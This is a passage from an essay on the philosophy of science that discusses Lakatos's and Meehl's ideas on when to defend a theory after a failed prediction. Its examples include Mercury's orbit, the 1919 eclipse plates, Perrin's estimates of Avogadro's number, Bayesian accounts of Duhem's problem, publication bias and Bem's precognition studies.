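The American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the hard core instead. In 1894 he suggested that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016, rather than exactly 2 as in Newton's law. This accounted for Mercury's motion, but it would have turned the moon's orbit by an extra 140 or so seconds of arc per century, and Ernest Brown's calculations of the moon's motion soon ruled that out. Hall's proposal was easier to test than the Vulcan hypothesis because it applied to every orbit.

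In his essay in the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, Lakatos wrote that astronomers accepted Mercury's motion as a falsification of Newton's theory 85 years after they had accepted it as an anomaly. The time from Le Verrier's report to Einstein's calculation was 56 years. Either way, astronomers kept the theory for decades despite a result that contradicted it, and they had no better one.

### The eclipse plates of 1919

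Einstein's theory also needed a defence, during the eclipse test that Popper admired. Meehl noted that philosophers usually told the story in a "somewhat idealized" form. British astronomers photographed the eclipse from Sobral in Brazil and from the island of Príncipe, off West Africa. They used two telescopes at Sobral and one at Príncipe, and obtained three values for the bending of starlight, in seconds of arc:

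| Telescope | Measured bending | Difference from Einstein's 1.75 | Difference from the Newtonian 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch lens | 1.98 | +0.23 | +1.11 |
| Príncipe, astrographic | 1.61 | −0.14 | +0.74 |
| Sobral, astrographic | 0.93 | −0.82 | +0.06 |

The third value was almost exactly the Newtonian one. The astronomers blamed the instrument, which is the second step in Meehl's sequence. They gave the value little weight because they thought the sun's heat had distorted the mirror that fed light into the telescope.

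The decision mattered because a simple average of the three values is 1.51, which is closer to Einstein's prediction than to 0.87 but not very close. The Príncipe result came from only two usable plates and had a standard error of about 0.44, so it could not rule out 0.87. Most of the case for Einstein therefore depended on seven plates from the 4-inch lens.

The astronomers did have a reason independent of the result. They developed some of the plates soon after the eclipse and recorded that the focus had changed, long before anyone measured the stars' positions. The bending calculated from these plates also depended on how the astronomers interpreted the blur. It was about 0.9 if the heat had changed the scale of the images and about 1.5 if it had only smeared them.

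In 1979, astronomers at Greenwich measured the same plates again with modern equipment and got 1.55, with a standard error of 0.34. That is compatible with Einstein's value and about two standard errors from the Newtonian one, so it was reasonable to blame the telescope in 1919. If the 1919 astronomers had looked for a fault only after seeing the 0.93 result, we would have more reason to suspect them of saving a favourite theory.

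### Hidden differences and failed replications

Psychologists faced the same kind of decision in 2015, when a large group of researchers repeated 100 published studies and rated only 39% of the effects as replicated. Some defenders of the original findings proposed that a replication had failed because of a *hidden moderator*, an unnoticed difference between the studies that changes the effect, such as students coming from another country. These defenders were blaming the ceteris paribus clause. Rubin reports that critics have called this explanation ad hoc, unsupported and a "cop-out". Some have added that, taken to the extreme, it would undermine all direct replication, since no two studies are exactly alike.

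Rubin traces the disagreement to different ideas of what a theory is. Popper treats a theory as a universal statement, such as "all swans are white", which a black swan refutes. Lakatos thinks a theory specifies a cause, such as "something about being a swan makes a bird white". A black swan does not refute that, because another cause may have interfered. Rubin concludes that many failed replications are a crisis for a follower of Popper, while a follower of Lakatos can use them to develop the theory. The amended theory might say that being a swan causes whiteness except in Australia, where it causes blackness.

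Rubin also considers a compromise in which researchers accept the ceteris paribus clause during a test, so that a failure can refute a causal theory. He objects that they would be accepting something they doubt before and after the test. His objection is fair if researchers claim a strict refutation. But the earlier calculation only requires them to estimate how probable the clause is, and a failure can still make the theory much less probable.

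The exception for Australia is ad hoc in Lakatos's first sense because it predicts nothing beyond the black swans that prompted it. Attributing the colour to a gene would improve the exception, since it would then predict that eggs moved from Australia to Europe still produce black swans. Rubin agrees that a progressive programme needs successful new predictions.

But he goes further and argues that from a Lakatosian perspective, even numerous failed replications should not affect confidence in the hard core, only confidence that the wider programme is progressive. These two kinds of confidence are hard to separate. Lakatos himself wrote that scientists might have to abandon a hard core once its programme stopped predicting new facts. A programme's past successes are also particular results. If nobody can replicate one under similar conditions, it may have been a fluke, and the theory should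 lose the credit for it.

Often, though, the studies' results differ only by chance. If the stained-glass study found a lead of 3 patches with 100 children per group, and a replication of the same size found a lead of 0.5, the first result would be significant and the second would not. But chance alone would produce a gap of at least 2.5 patches between two such studies about 21% of the time. With 1,000 children per group, it would do so less than once in 10,000 times, so a hidden difference would be worth looking for.

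The best way to look for a hidden moderator is to include both conditions in a new study. If the psychologist thinks the first town's churches had more coloured glass, the new study could compare liturgical children with other children in the same town, using some towns with much glass and some with little. If the liturgical children's true lead is 3 patches in the first kind of town and zero in the second, the psychologist would need about 275 children in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the leads. Testing that many children is a lot of work, which may be why people propose hidden moderators more often than they test them.

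### What belongs to the hard core?

This assumes that the researcher knows which claims to protect. For Newton's theory, Lakatos identified them as the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. He said they were irrefutable because the theory's supporters had decided to treat them that way. In a footnote he added that a hard core develops slowly, through trial and error, but he did not discuss the process.

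Psychological theories are harder to divide into a core and a periphery. In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, Meehl answers the question of how to identify a theory's core with "I don't know". According to these notes, he gave only two examples from psychology and seemed to expect experts in each field to recognise the essential parts.

Experts may disagree about what belongs to a theory's hard core, and the answer can decide whether the theory survives. Meehl's conjecture about schizotypy, for example, includes a single dominant gene. If that gene is part of the hard core, the later discovery that a great many genes contribute to schizophrenia refutes the theory. If the core is only that schizotypes are a distinct class, a defender can drop the claim about the gene and keep the theory.

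A psychologist can limit this freedom by writing down, before the test, the core and the results that would count against it. It also helps to ask what the core would predict without the parts that the defender is willing to give up. A psychologist might retreat from "stained glass sharpens attention to colour" to "childhood surroundings affect perception". Hardly anyone would dispute the second claim, but it doesn't imply that liturgical children will name colours faster, so it would gain almost no support if they did.

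## Deciding whether a theory has earned a defence

If the liturgical children do not name colours faster, the psychologist could check the colour-naming test, look for an influence that held those children back, and run the study again. That might take a year that might be better used on another theory. Meehl thought the decision to defend a theory in this way should depend on what it had already achieved.

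### The Lakatos principle and the Salmon principle

The title of Meehl's second 1990 paper refers to two principles that warrant a Lakatosian defence. The first, which he named after Lakatos, allows researchers to defend a theory after a failed prediction only if the theory has "accumulated credit by strong successes" (quoted in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*). Even then, the defence must avoid all three kinds of ad hoc amendment.

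Under the second principle, which Meehl named after the American philosopher Wesley Salmon, a theory earns credit mainly by predicting facts that would be improbable without it. If the theory were worthless, its success would be what Meehl called a "damn strange coincidence". *Appraising and Amending Theories* quotes the underlying maxim that anyone who wants to understand causes should not make a policy of attributing replicable patterns to such coincidences. The word "replicable" matters because thousands of researchers make predictions every year and some predictions will be right by luck, but a lucky success is unlikely to recur in a second laboratory.

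By this standard, the stained-glass theory would earn almost no credit from 20 successful tests of colour if the liturgical children would have done better on them anyway because of social class.

### Perrin's estimates of Avogadro's number

Salmon and other philosophers often illustrate this reasoning with the work of the French physicist Jean Perrin. Around 1900, some eminent scientists still doubted that molecules existed. If they do exist, 32 grams of oxygen, 2 grams of hydrogen, and the corresponding amount (one mole) of any other substance should all contain the same number of them, known as Avogadro's number. Perrin estimated this number in several ways, collected other physicists' estimates, and listed 13 values in his 1913 book *Les Atomes*. The table gives eight of them.

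| Source of the estimate | Molecules per mole, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| How easily gases flow | 6.2 |
| How floating grains thin out with height | 6.83 |
| How far floating grains wander | 6.88 |
| How milky a fluid becomes near its critical point | 7.5 |
| How strongly air scatters blue light | 6.0 |
| The radiation from a hot cavity | 6.4 |
| The electric charge on tiny drops | 6.8 |
| The helium that radium produces | 6.4 |

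For the second estimate, Perrin put microscopic grains of resin in water and counted them at different heights. Random motion kept them from all sinking to the bottom, and their number halved with about every 30 micrometres of height. Oxygen in the atmosphere would thin out in the same way, but its density would halve about every 5.4 kilometres, which is 180 million times as far. If grains and molecules obey the same law, a grain's weight in water must be about 180 million times that of an oxygen molecule. Perrin knew the size and density of his grains, so he could calculate the weight of one molecule and then how many make up 32 grams.

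The last estimate used completely different evidence. Physicists counted the particles that radium shoots out, each of which becomes a helium atom, and measured how much helium accumulated.

All 13 of Perrin's values lie between 6.0 and 7.5. Suppose there were no such number, and each method could have given any result from 1 to 10 in these units, with equal chances on a logarithmic scale. Four of the values came from floating grains and another four from radioactivity, so they may share errors, and it is safer to treat the 13 as only six independent estimates. Six such estimates would all fall within a band this narrow only about once in 21,000 times.

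The agreement among Perrin's 13 values was better evidence that molecules exist than for their exact number. The values average 6.6, about 10% above the modern value of 6.02, and all four estimates from floating grains were too high.

Philosophers disagree about why Perrin's argument works. Many see it as an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept that molecules exist because nothing else explains the agreement so well. Nancy Cartwright, whose view Deborah Mayo (1986) discusses, generally distrusts such inferences, but thinks Perrin was reasoning about causes, which controlled experiments can test independently. On her reading, his results support the claim that molecules cause these effects, but don't lend the same support to every theory he used in his calculations.

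### Why near misses count

A theory can also earn credit from a prediction that was slightly wrong, because even a near miss on a risky prediction may be a strange coincidence if the theory is false. Meehl's corroboration index gives near misses a score, but this reason for counting them doesn't depend on the index.

Dorling's *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) gives an extreme example. If magnetism comes from electric charges circulating inside matter, reversing the magnetisation of a hanging iron rod should make it twist by a calculable amount. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas tested this in 1915 and reported that the prediction was right. By about 1920, other experimenters had found that the rod twisted only about half as much as predicted. Physicists still took the experiment as strong support for the theory. The missing factor of two came from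 the electron's spin, which nobody knew about in 1915.

Dorling put the odds against some unknown cause having halved the twist at 1,000 to 1 or more. But he thought it even less likely that the rod would twist by this amount if magnetism had nothing to do with circulating charges. If the chance of that was 1 in 100,000, the failed prediction multiplied the theory's odds by about 100. In general, a near miss supports a theory if a true theory with a faulty auxiliary would produce it more often than a false theory would.

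The stained-glass theory doesn't do so well. Suppose it predicts a lead of 1.5 to 2.5 patches a minute, and that if it is false, all differences of up to 5 patches either way are equally likely. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance that an auxiliary is wrong, in which case a true theory is equally likely to produce any lead from 0 to 4. In a study large enough to ignore sampling error, a miss by less than half a patch would then happen 10% of the time whether the theory is true or false. That miss would leave the odds unchanged, as would any other lead from 0 to 4 patches outside the predicted range. If a faulty auxiliary could only produce leads between 1 and 3 patches, the same near miss would double the odds.

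### From a good record to the truth

Meehl wanted to infer from a theory's track record in past tests that it is fairly close to the truth and therefore worth repairing. Lakatos thought that nothing in Popper's philosophy justified this inference. Meehl disagreed, and in 1990 he wrote a working paper whose title, as listed by the University of Minnesota, includes the words "Against Lakatos' 'sheer leap of faith'".

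The coincidence argument applies here too. If a theory were completely wrong about how the world works, its repeated success in risky tests would seem miraculous, so philosophers call this the miracle argument. Popper had treated corroboration and verisimilitude as separate ideas, and the connection between them was unclear. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* quotes the psychologist Donald Campbell, who dismissed verisimilitude "before Meehl" as "mere handwashing" and considered both ideas ad hoc additions to Popper's philosophy.

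The usual objection is that successful theories have often been false. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Priestley believed that metals lose a substance called phlogiston when they burn, leaving a powder, and that hydrogen was more or less pure phlogiston. He therefore expected heating the powder in hydrogen to turn it back into metal. It did, although phlogiston does not exist. The philosopher Martin Carrier used cases like this against the miracle argument, and Meehl responded in a 1992 paper that, according to its title, drew a lesson from Carrier's counter-examples.

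A few such cases do not refute Meehl's claim, because he thought the connection between good scientific practice and success was only statistical. In *Cliometric Metatheory*, he complained that philosophers argued from favourite episodes instead of sampling the history of science at random. Suppose that one theory in ten is close to the truth and always passes its tests, while the others pass a risky test one time in 30. About 23% of the theories that pass one such test will then be far from the truth, but only about 1% of those that pass two independent tests. We should therefore expect some false theories to have one striking success, but many false theories with several would count much more strongly against his claim.

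Meehl could also reply that the phlogiston theory was partly right, since burning and rusting are the same kind of process. But almost any theory is right about something. Popper's exact definition of verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth, failed, and without an agreed replacement, this reply could explain away every counter-example.

A more careful reply is to identify the part of the theory that produced the success. Priestley's success depended on the idea that heating in hydrogen reverses what burning does to a metal, which chemists kept after they gave up phlogiston. The same check is useful before a Lakatosian defence, because a theory's successes may have come from claims outside its hard core. If the psychologist's best predictions all relied on an established finding about how children learn colour words, she has little reason to protect the claim about stained glass on the strength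 of those predictions.

### How the blame divides

Duhem's problem, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, is the difficulty of deciding what to blame for a failed prediction. Jon Dorling argued in 1979 that probability theory can divide the blame between a theory and its auxiliary assumptions, and Michael Strevens published a general formula for doing so in 2001. Their work helps explain why a theory's track record matters.

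Suppose a prediction from one theory and one auxiliary fails. Before the test, the auxiliary had a 60% probability of being true, whether or not the theory was true. The prediction can't fail if both are true, and we assume it is equally likely to fail in the other three cases. The table shows the result for theories that started at 90% and 50%.

| | 90% theory: before | After | 50% theory: before | After |
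|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 54% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Only the theory true | 36% | 78% | 20% | 29% |
| Only the auxiliary true | 6% | 13% | 30% | 43% |
| Both false | 4% | 9% | 20% | 29% |

The probability of the first theory falls from 90% to 78%, and that of its auxiliary falls much further, from 60% to 13%. The second theory falls from 50% to 29%, while its auxiliary falls only to 43%. In general, if the theory has probability *p* and the auxiliary has probability *a*, the theory's new probability is *p*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *pa*).

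Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, emphasises that a person who keeps a well-supported theory in this way isn't necessarily biased. Keeping the theory follows from the calculation, but a person who started at 90% out of loyalty would get the same protection. The Salmon principle is therefore needed to ensure that the 90% comes from risky successes.

A good record protects a theory much less when the auxiliaries are well supported. If the psychologist had checked the colour-naming test thoroughly and raised the auxiliary's probability to 95%, the same failure would reduce the first theory's probability to 31% and the second's to 5%.

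The assumption that the failure was equally likely in the other three cases matters just as much. Dorling's own example was the moon, which astronomers had found to be gradually speeding up in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the observed rate from Newton's theory in 1787, and astronomers regarded this as a triumph. In 1853 John Couch Adams found a mistake in the derivation. Newton's theory really accounted for only about half of the effect. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that nothing noticeably changes the Earth's rotation. (The tides slow it down, so the moon seems to speed up.)

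Dorling estimated that astronomers gave Newton's theory a probability of 90% and the assumption about the Earth 60%, as in our example. But almost every serious rival had the same trouble with the moon. He thought that rivals that could explain the effect without changing the assumption had only 2% of the rivals' total probability. On these figures, Newton's theory falls only to 89.7%, while the assumption falls to 0.3%. Even if the theory starts at about 60% and the assumption at 90%, the theory falls only to 56%, while the assumption falls to 7%. An auxiliary can therefore lose far more probability than the theory even if it was more probable to begin with.

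Dorling thought this rarely happens in the social sciences, because one can usually find a plausible rival that predicts the result that counts against a theory. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, and nearly everyone who rejected his theory expected them to rise. Suppose that every rival to the stained-glass theory predicts no lead for the liturgical children, and that if the theory is true but an auxiliary is faulty, there is a 50% chance of no lead. If the children then show no lead, the theory's probability falls from 90% to 64%, or from 50% to 17%.

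Gershman identifies another assumption, that the defender can find a replacement auxiliary that makes the failure unsurprising. In the stained-glass case, "the test was faulty" explains the missing lead only half the time. A specific fault, such as a ceiling on the scores that hid any difference, would explain it better, but the psychologist would need evidence of the ceiling.

### What a success buys

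We can now take Meehl's bank account metaphor fairly literally. In the original example, each failure multiplies the odds on the theory by 0.4. If later predictions depend on different auxiliaries, each also with a 60% probability, a theory that starts with a 90% probability falls to 78% after one failure, 59% after two and 37% after three. The number of failures a success can offset depends on how often a worthless theory would have had the same success.

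| How often a worthless theory succeeds | One success multiplies the odds by | Successes needed to make up for one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 30 | 18 | 1, which covers three failures |
| 1 time in 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 4 times in 5 | 1.15 | 7 |

These figures assume that a true theory with a false auxiliary succeeds only as often as a worthless one. The last row resembles a field in which common sense usually gives the right direction. In such a field, a theory could have six successes for every failure and still lose credit. The successes must also be independent.

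Mayo argues in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that this kind of calculation doesn't solve Duhem's problem, because it doesn't show which hypothesis researchers ought to blame. Hartmann (2024) defends the Bayesian approach in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, but doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos.

Mayo has a point, because the calculation only works out the consequences of probabilities that someone has supplied. A separate test of the auxiliary can settle much more. If the psychologist finds that the colour-naming test was faulty, the first theory goes back to 90%, since the failure no longer counts against it. If she could be certain that the test was sound, the theory would be refuted. The calculation is most useful before this check, when she is deciding whether it is worth the effort. Followers of Popper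 can use such checks too. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that auxiliaries can be corroborated separately, and that researchers can use this corroboration to decide what to blame for a failed prediction. It also argues that this approach handles Duhem's problem as well as the Bayesian one does.

### Is it verification under another name?

Hayes's charge that Meehl was recommending verification is partly right. Meehl did let successes count in a theory's favour, and a theory with enough of them can survive a failure. But he required those successes to come from risky predictions, whereas someone who just collects confirmations could count all 20 of the tests on which the liturgical children did better. Calling Meehl's method a strict form of verification would not change that requirement.

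Hayes made a stronger complaint, that Meehl recognised the value of tying theories more closely to their auxiliaries and experimental conditions but rejected that course because it didn't suit the theories he preferred, which were about hidden entities such as the gene for schizotypy. The earlier calculation supports Hayes on the value of better auxiliaries, since raising an auxiliary's probability from 60% to 95% made a failed prediction far more damaging to the theory. But researchers can improve their auxiliaries and also make riskier predictions, as physicists do.

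Hayes added that psychology was still progressing slowly 25 years after Meehl's 1978 article. That is weak evidence against Meehl's advice, because most psychologists had not followed it and kept testing directional predictions.

### Mayo on excusing failures

In *Heads I win, tails you lose*, Mayo argues that it is right to count a success for a theory while excusing a failure whenever the test could easily have missed the effect. Her example is the blurred eclipse plates of 1919. If all the plates had been that bad, astronomers would have found no bending of starlight, but this would not have been evidence that there was none.

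Suppose an instrument detects a real effect only 10% of the time, and reports an effect 1% of the time when none exists. A detection multiplies the odds that the effect exists by 10, while a failure to detect it multiplies them by only 0.91. This difference comes entirely from the instrument, so a researcher can justifiably give a detection much more weight than a failure. But repeated failures add up, and 20 independent ones with this instrument would reduce the odds to about 15% of what they were.

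Meehl wrote that a researcher who counts a successful prediction in favour of a theory, but doesn't count a failed one against it, seems to be playing "heads I win, tails you lose". He went on to defend the practice for precise predictions, because errors in the theory and the auxiliary assumptions would rarely cancel out. Mayo thinks his description was wrong because a weak test can miss a real effect. Her criticism is fair if she means that Meehl overlooked this simpler explanation, but they agree that the practice can be reasonable.

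They also agree on what makes a success valuable. Alan Chalmers, who wrote a popular textbook on the philosophy of science, once raised cases of this kind as an objection to Mayo's account of severe tests, but he changed his mind and added an appendix to the book before it was published. He took from her the question of whether the success would have been likely if the theory were false, which is also behind the Salmon principle.

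Mayo's defence applies only if the researcher can show that the test was weak. If the psychologist would have accepted a lead of one patch as a success, she can't call a study of 1,000 children per group insensitive just because it found no lead.

### How much credit is enough?

Meehl preferred guidelines to strict rules and set no minimum record that a theory needs to earn a defence. A generous researcher can therefore decide that almost any record is good enough.

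One possible standard is that a theory should still be more probable than not after the failure. In the simple example, with an auxiliary that is 60% likely to be true, the theory must start above 71%. If the auxiliary is 80% likely, the theory must start above 83%, and if it is 95% likely, above 95%. The threshold therefore depends on how easily something other than the theory could have caused the failure.

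Meehl gave theories in soft psychology at most about a one in ten chance. Raising that to 71% means multiplying a theory's odds by about 22. In the account above, one success that had a 1 in 30 chance of occurring by luck falls slightly short, and two would be more than enough. A theory that makes directional predictions would need seven independent successes if each had an even chance of occurring by luck, and 23 if common sense usually gave the right answer.

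"More probable than not" is a debatable standard. A theory with a 20% probability may be worth defending if every alternative is worse, or if the necessary check takes only an afternoon.

### Theories without a record

A new theory has had no chance to earn credit, so a strict reading of the Lakatos principle would have scientists abandon it after its first failure. Lakatos himself wanted scientists to be lenient with young research programmes, because even good ones may take years to produce their first success.

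A new theory can sometimes earn credit by explaining known facts. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, accounted for the known discrepancy in Mercury's motion without any number he could adjust to fit. It would have been a strange coincidence for a false theory to give the right value, even one astronomers already knew. The theory therefore had some credit more than three years before the eclipse test. A psychologist can look for similar evidence in old data if she did not use them to build the theory.

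The English physician William Prout proposed in 1815 that the weight of every atom is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine atoms seemed to weigh about 35.5 times as much as hydrogen atoms, and some of Prout's defenders blamed impure samples. A century later, physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of atoms weighing about 35 and 37 times as much, so Prout had been roughly right about the individual atoms. Some philosophers use this story to argue that scientists should be free to defend failing theories, but Meehl called it "dramatic because atypical".

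Defending Prout's hypothesis may not be an exception to Meehl's principles. The hypothesis had failed for chlorine, but many other elements had weights very close to whole numbers. In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that the chance of so many near misses happening by accident was no more than about 1 in 1,000.

The stained-glass theory has nothing similar. The psychologist can still reasonably spend a week checking whether her colour-naming test gives a child the same score twice, because she would need to know that for any theory about colour. She has much less reason to spend five years looking for a hidden moderator.

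## Judging a body of evidence for a speculative claim

Most people learn about a theory's track record from a literature review. Suppose a review reports that 16 of 20 published studies found what the theory predicted. In his 1990 paper on research summaries, Meehl argued that such tallies are almost impossible to interpret. He listed ten factors that distort them in opposite directions and by unknown amounts.

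### The ten factors

| Factor | What goes wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Loose derivation | The prediction depends on unstated steps of common sense | Good theories look bad |
| 2. Doubtful auxiliaries | A measure or a manipulation doesn't work as assumed | Good theories look bad |
| 3. Doubtful ceteris paribus clause | Another influence works against the predicted effect | Good theories look bad |
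| 4. Experimenter error | Staff run the study or record the answers wrongly | Good theories look bad |
| 5. Low power | The study is too small to detect the effect | Good theories look bad |
| 6. Crud factor | Variables correlate for reasons unrelated to the theory | Poor theories look good |
| 7. Pilot studies | Researchers drop predictions that fail in a small trial | Poor theories look good |
| 8. Selective submission | Researchers don't send their failures to journals | Poor theories look good |
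| 9. Selective publication | Editors and referees prefer successes | Poor theories look good |
| 10. Overstated validity | Researchers treat a test as if it measured only the trait in its name | Either |

Low power is the easiest of the first five to cure, and Meehl could not understand why psychologists put up with it. He imagined a chemist who tests for acids with papers, knowing that 40% of them give the wrong answer. If a theory correctly predicted that 100 substances were acids, the chemist would report about 60 successes and 40 failures. A psychologist whose studies have 60% power would likewise report about 40 failures in 100 tests of a correct theory.

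Meehl called the tenth factor a "detached validation claim". For example, a researcher lists earlier studies of an introversion questionnaire, some favourable and some not, and notes that in the better ones its scores correlated at 0.40 to 0.50 with introversion. The researcher then treats the scores as introversion for the rest of the article, although the other things the questionnaire measures could produce the predicted result or hide it.

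### Pilot studies and file drawers

By a pilot study, Meehl meant a small version of the main study, not a check that the equipment works. When he asked for a show of hands at his lectures, almost everyone said they ran them. Researchers reasonably use pilots to see whether an effect seems to exist and to estimate how many people they will need to detect it. But a pilot that finds no effect is evidence against the theory, and hardly anyone publishes it. Meehl thought that hundreds of such results went unpublished every year, or thousands counting student projects. He had left such results unpublished himself and did not consider it dishonest.

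Meehl then described a limiting case. Suppose researchers derive 100 directional predictions from a worthless theory, in a field where every true difference is 0.2 standard deviations. About 50 of the predictions will have the right sign by luck. If the pilot studies were accurate enough, the researchers would drop the other 50, test the correct ones on huge samples, and publish 50 successes and no failures. Researchers could produce a perfect record for any worthless theory this way. Meehl called this a nightmare that only limited time and money prevent, and wrote that nobody knew how far the social sciences were from it.

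Real pilots are less accurate. Suppose they have 20 people per group, and the researchers run the main study whenever the pilot result is in the predicted direction. They will keep about 37 predictions with the right sign and 13 with the wrong one. If the main studies have 1,000 people per group, about 74% of them will succeed. If the pilots had 100 people per group instead, the researchers would keep 46 right predictions and 4 wrong ones, and the success rate would rise to 92%, so more careful pilots make the worthless theory look better.

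Meehl found evidence of selective submission in his own files. While sorting through his old research when his department moved to a new building, he found quite a few adequately sized studies that he had never submitted because they showed no trend. He had also held back several experiments on whether rats learn a maze before they receive any reward, because the p-values were around .10. He asked colleagues and students whether they submitted successes and failures even-handedly, and none claimed to. People who had worked as editors and referees admitted to a similar preference for successes. Meehl had no hard data on either habit.

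Some of Meehl's colleagues defended themselves by quoting Fisher, who held that a significant result shows something while a nonsignificant one proves nothing. Meehl replied that a researcher who will count the result only if it is positive arguably should not have done the experiment.

### How much a good record tells us

Meehl calculated how these factors could affect two theories, one true and one worthless. In his example, the true theory predicts a correlation whose actual size is 0.50, so an ordinary study has 96% power to detect it. But each study also depends on two auxiliaries, each with an 85% chance of being right, a ceteris paribus clause with an 80% chance of holding, and a 90% chance that the experimenter did everything as described. Meehl assumed that the prediction fails if any of these is wrong. The worthless theory succeeds 43% of the time because the background correlations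 are about 0.40, partly because pilot studies have weeded out the weaker ones. Journals receive and publish every success, but only about a quarter of the failures.

| | True theory | Worthless theory |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 100 studies | 50 | 43 |
| Failures in 100 studies | 50 | 57 |
| Failures that reach print | 13 | 15 |
| Successes as a share of published studies | 79% | 74% |

(Meehl gave the true theory 59 successes and a published rate of 84%, but he seems to have multiplied by the probability of only one of the two auxiliaries.) Sixteen successes in 20 published studies is a typical record for the true theory, but on these figures it multiplies the theory's odds by only about 1.2.

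Meehl was too hard on the true theory in one respect. Background correlations would sometimes produce the predicted result even in a study with a faulty auxiliary. If that happened 43% of the time, the true theory's published success rate would be 90%, and a typical record of 18 successes in 20 would multiply its odds by nearly 5. But a reader would have to know that these figures were right for the field, and Meehl pointed out that they vary a great deal. A well-funded researcher who uses questionnaires can easily test thousands of people, so the crud factor will often produce significant results even for a worthless theory. A student who has to test people one at a time may struggle to reach significance even with a good theory, so the worthless theory could have the better record.

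Publishing every failure would lower the success rates in the table from 79% and 74% to 50% and 43%. Even a reviewer with 100 studies still could not reliably tell the two theories apart, because chance typically moves the number of successes by about five.

### What registration repairs

Meehl wanted researchers to aim for at least 90% statistical power and report their pilot studies. He also wanted journals to set aside space for short accounts of failed pilots, and reviewers to state the power of every study with a negative result. Psychologists have since taken stronger measures against the selection of results. In *preregistration*, researchers file their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect data. In a *registered report*, a journal also reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the result.

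Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. They looked at the first hypothesis in each, which the result supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, calls the ordinary literature's record an "extraordinary winning streak".

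If researchers in both groups really succeeded 44% of the time, and unpublished failures explained the entire gap, only about one failure in 30 would be published in the ordinary journals. Selection that severe seems unlikely, so some of the ordinary papers probably turned failures into successes by changing the analysis or the hypothesis. The two groups may also have tested different kinds of claim, since a researcher who expects a negative result has a good reason to choose a format that guarantees publication. The comparison is therefore a strong reason to distrust the 96%, but we can't tell from it how much of the gap comes from each cause.

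Registered reports directly address selective submission and publication, and they let referees insist on enough power and ask for a check on a doubtful measure before the study starts. But registration does not shrink the crud factor or automatically reveal failed pilots. In Meehl's limiting case, the researchers could preregister every main study, and the worthless theory would still have a perfect record.

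Registering a vague prediction also doesn't make it precise. Suppose the psychologist with the stained-glass theory tests 1,000 children per group. If she can decide afterwards whether vivid surroundings should sharpen or dull attention, almost any study of this size will seem to support her. Registration makes her choose a direction, which is an improvement, but on the assumptions used earlier, a worthless theory would still pass about half the time, compared with about 9% if she registered a single value.

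### What Bem predicted

Precognition, the supposed ability to perceive future events, shows the effect of selection without the crud factor. In a typical test, a computer picks one of two targets at random after the participant has responded. Social class and vocabulary can't influence the computer's choice, so if precognition does not exist, people will be right exactly 50% of the time in the long run. A false claim then passes an ordinary significance test only 5% of the time, as most people expect.

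In *Feeling the Future*, the social psychologist Daryl Bem (2011) reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 Cornell University students. He reversed the order of events in familiar psychological effects, so that the supposed cause came after the response.

| Experiment | Task | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guess which of two curtains hides a picture | Over 50% correct for erotic pictures | 53.1% |
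| 2 | Choose between a picture and its mirror image; the wrong choice brings a flash of something unpleasant | Over 50% correct | 51.7% |
| 3 and 4 | Judge whether a picture is pleasant, then see a word that matches or clashes | Faster answers before a matching word | 15 and 16.5 milliseconds faster |
| 5 and 6 | Choose between two unpleasant pictures; the computer then flashes one repeatedly | Over 50% choose the one it will flash | 53.1% and 51.8% |
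| 6 | The same with erotic pictures | Under 50% | 48.2% |
| 7 | The same with milder pictures, shown ten times | Under 50% | 49.1%, not significant |
| 8 and 9 | Recall a list of words, then practise half of them | Better recall of the words to be practised | 2.3% and 4.2% on Bem's recall score |

Eight of the nine experiments gave significant results, and the average effect was 0.22 standard deviations.

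Bem predicted the directions of his effects. The only sizes he gave were the 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations typical of earlier studies, which he used to decide how many people to test. He took each direction from the ordinary version of the effect. For example, repeated exposure makes an unpleasant picture less unpleasant and an erotic one less exciting, so his two predictions in Experiment 6 go in opposite directions. Predicting a direction allows fewer results than predicting "some difference from chance".

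Bem's claim was much looser for the neutral pictures included for comparison in Experiments 5 and 6. People usually like a neutral picture more as they see it more often, until they get bored and like it less. Bem wrote that nobody could specify in advance how many exposures would work best, and he varied the number from four to ten. Overall, the neutral pictures showed no effect, which he attributed to the more exciting pictures in the same session. With ten exposures, people chose the picture they would later see repeatedly only 46.8% of the time, and he interpreted this as boredom caused by the later exposures. A figure above 50% would have fitted the ordinary effect of exposure, so he could have explained any result for these pictures.

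Bem then did what a Lakatosian defence requires and tested the boredom idea in a new experiment, the seventh. The result narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of .096. He blamed his decision to show the pictures long enough for people to see them consciously, and wrote that he wished he had kept to brief flashes. If that explanation is right, the experiment should succeed with brief flashes, but the article does not report such a test. He had also predicted a stronger effect in people who are easily bored, and he found one.

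### What else could have produced the results

If precognition does not exist, something besides luck must have contributed to Bem's results, because nine honestly run tests would produce eight or more significant results by luck less than once in a billion times. To check for faulty randomisation, Bem replaced the participants with random number generators. These scored between 49.5% and 50.4%, so a fault in the computer is unlikely.

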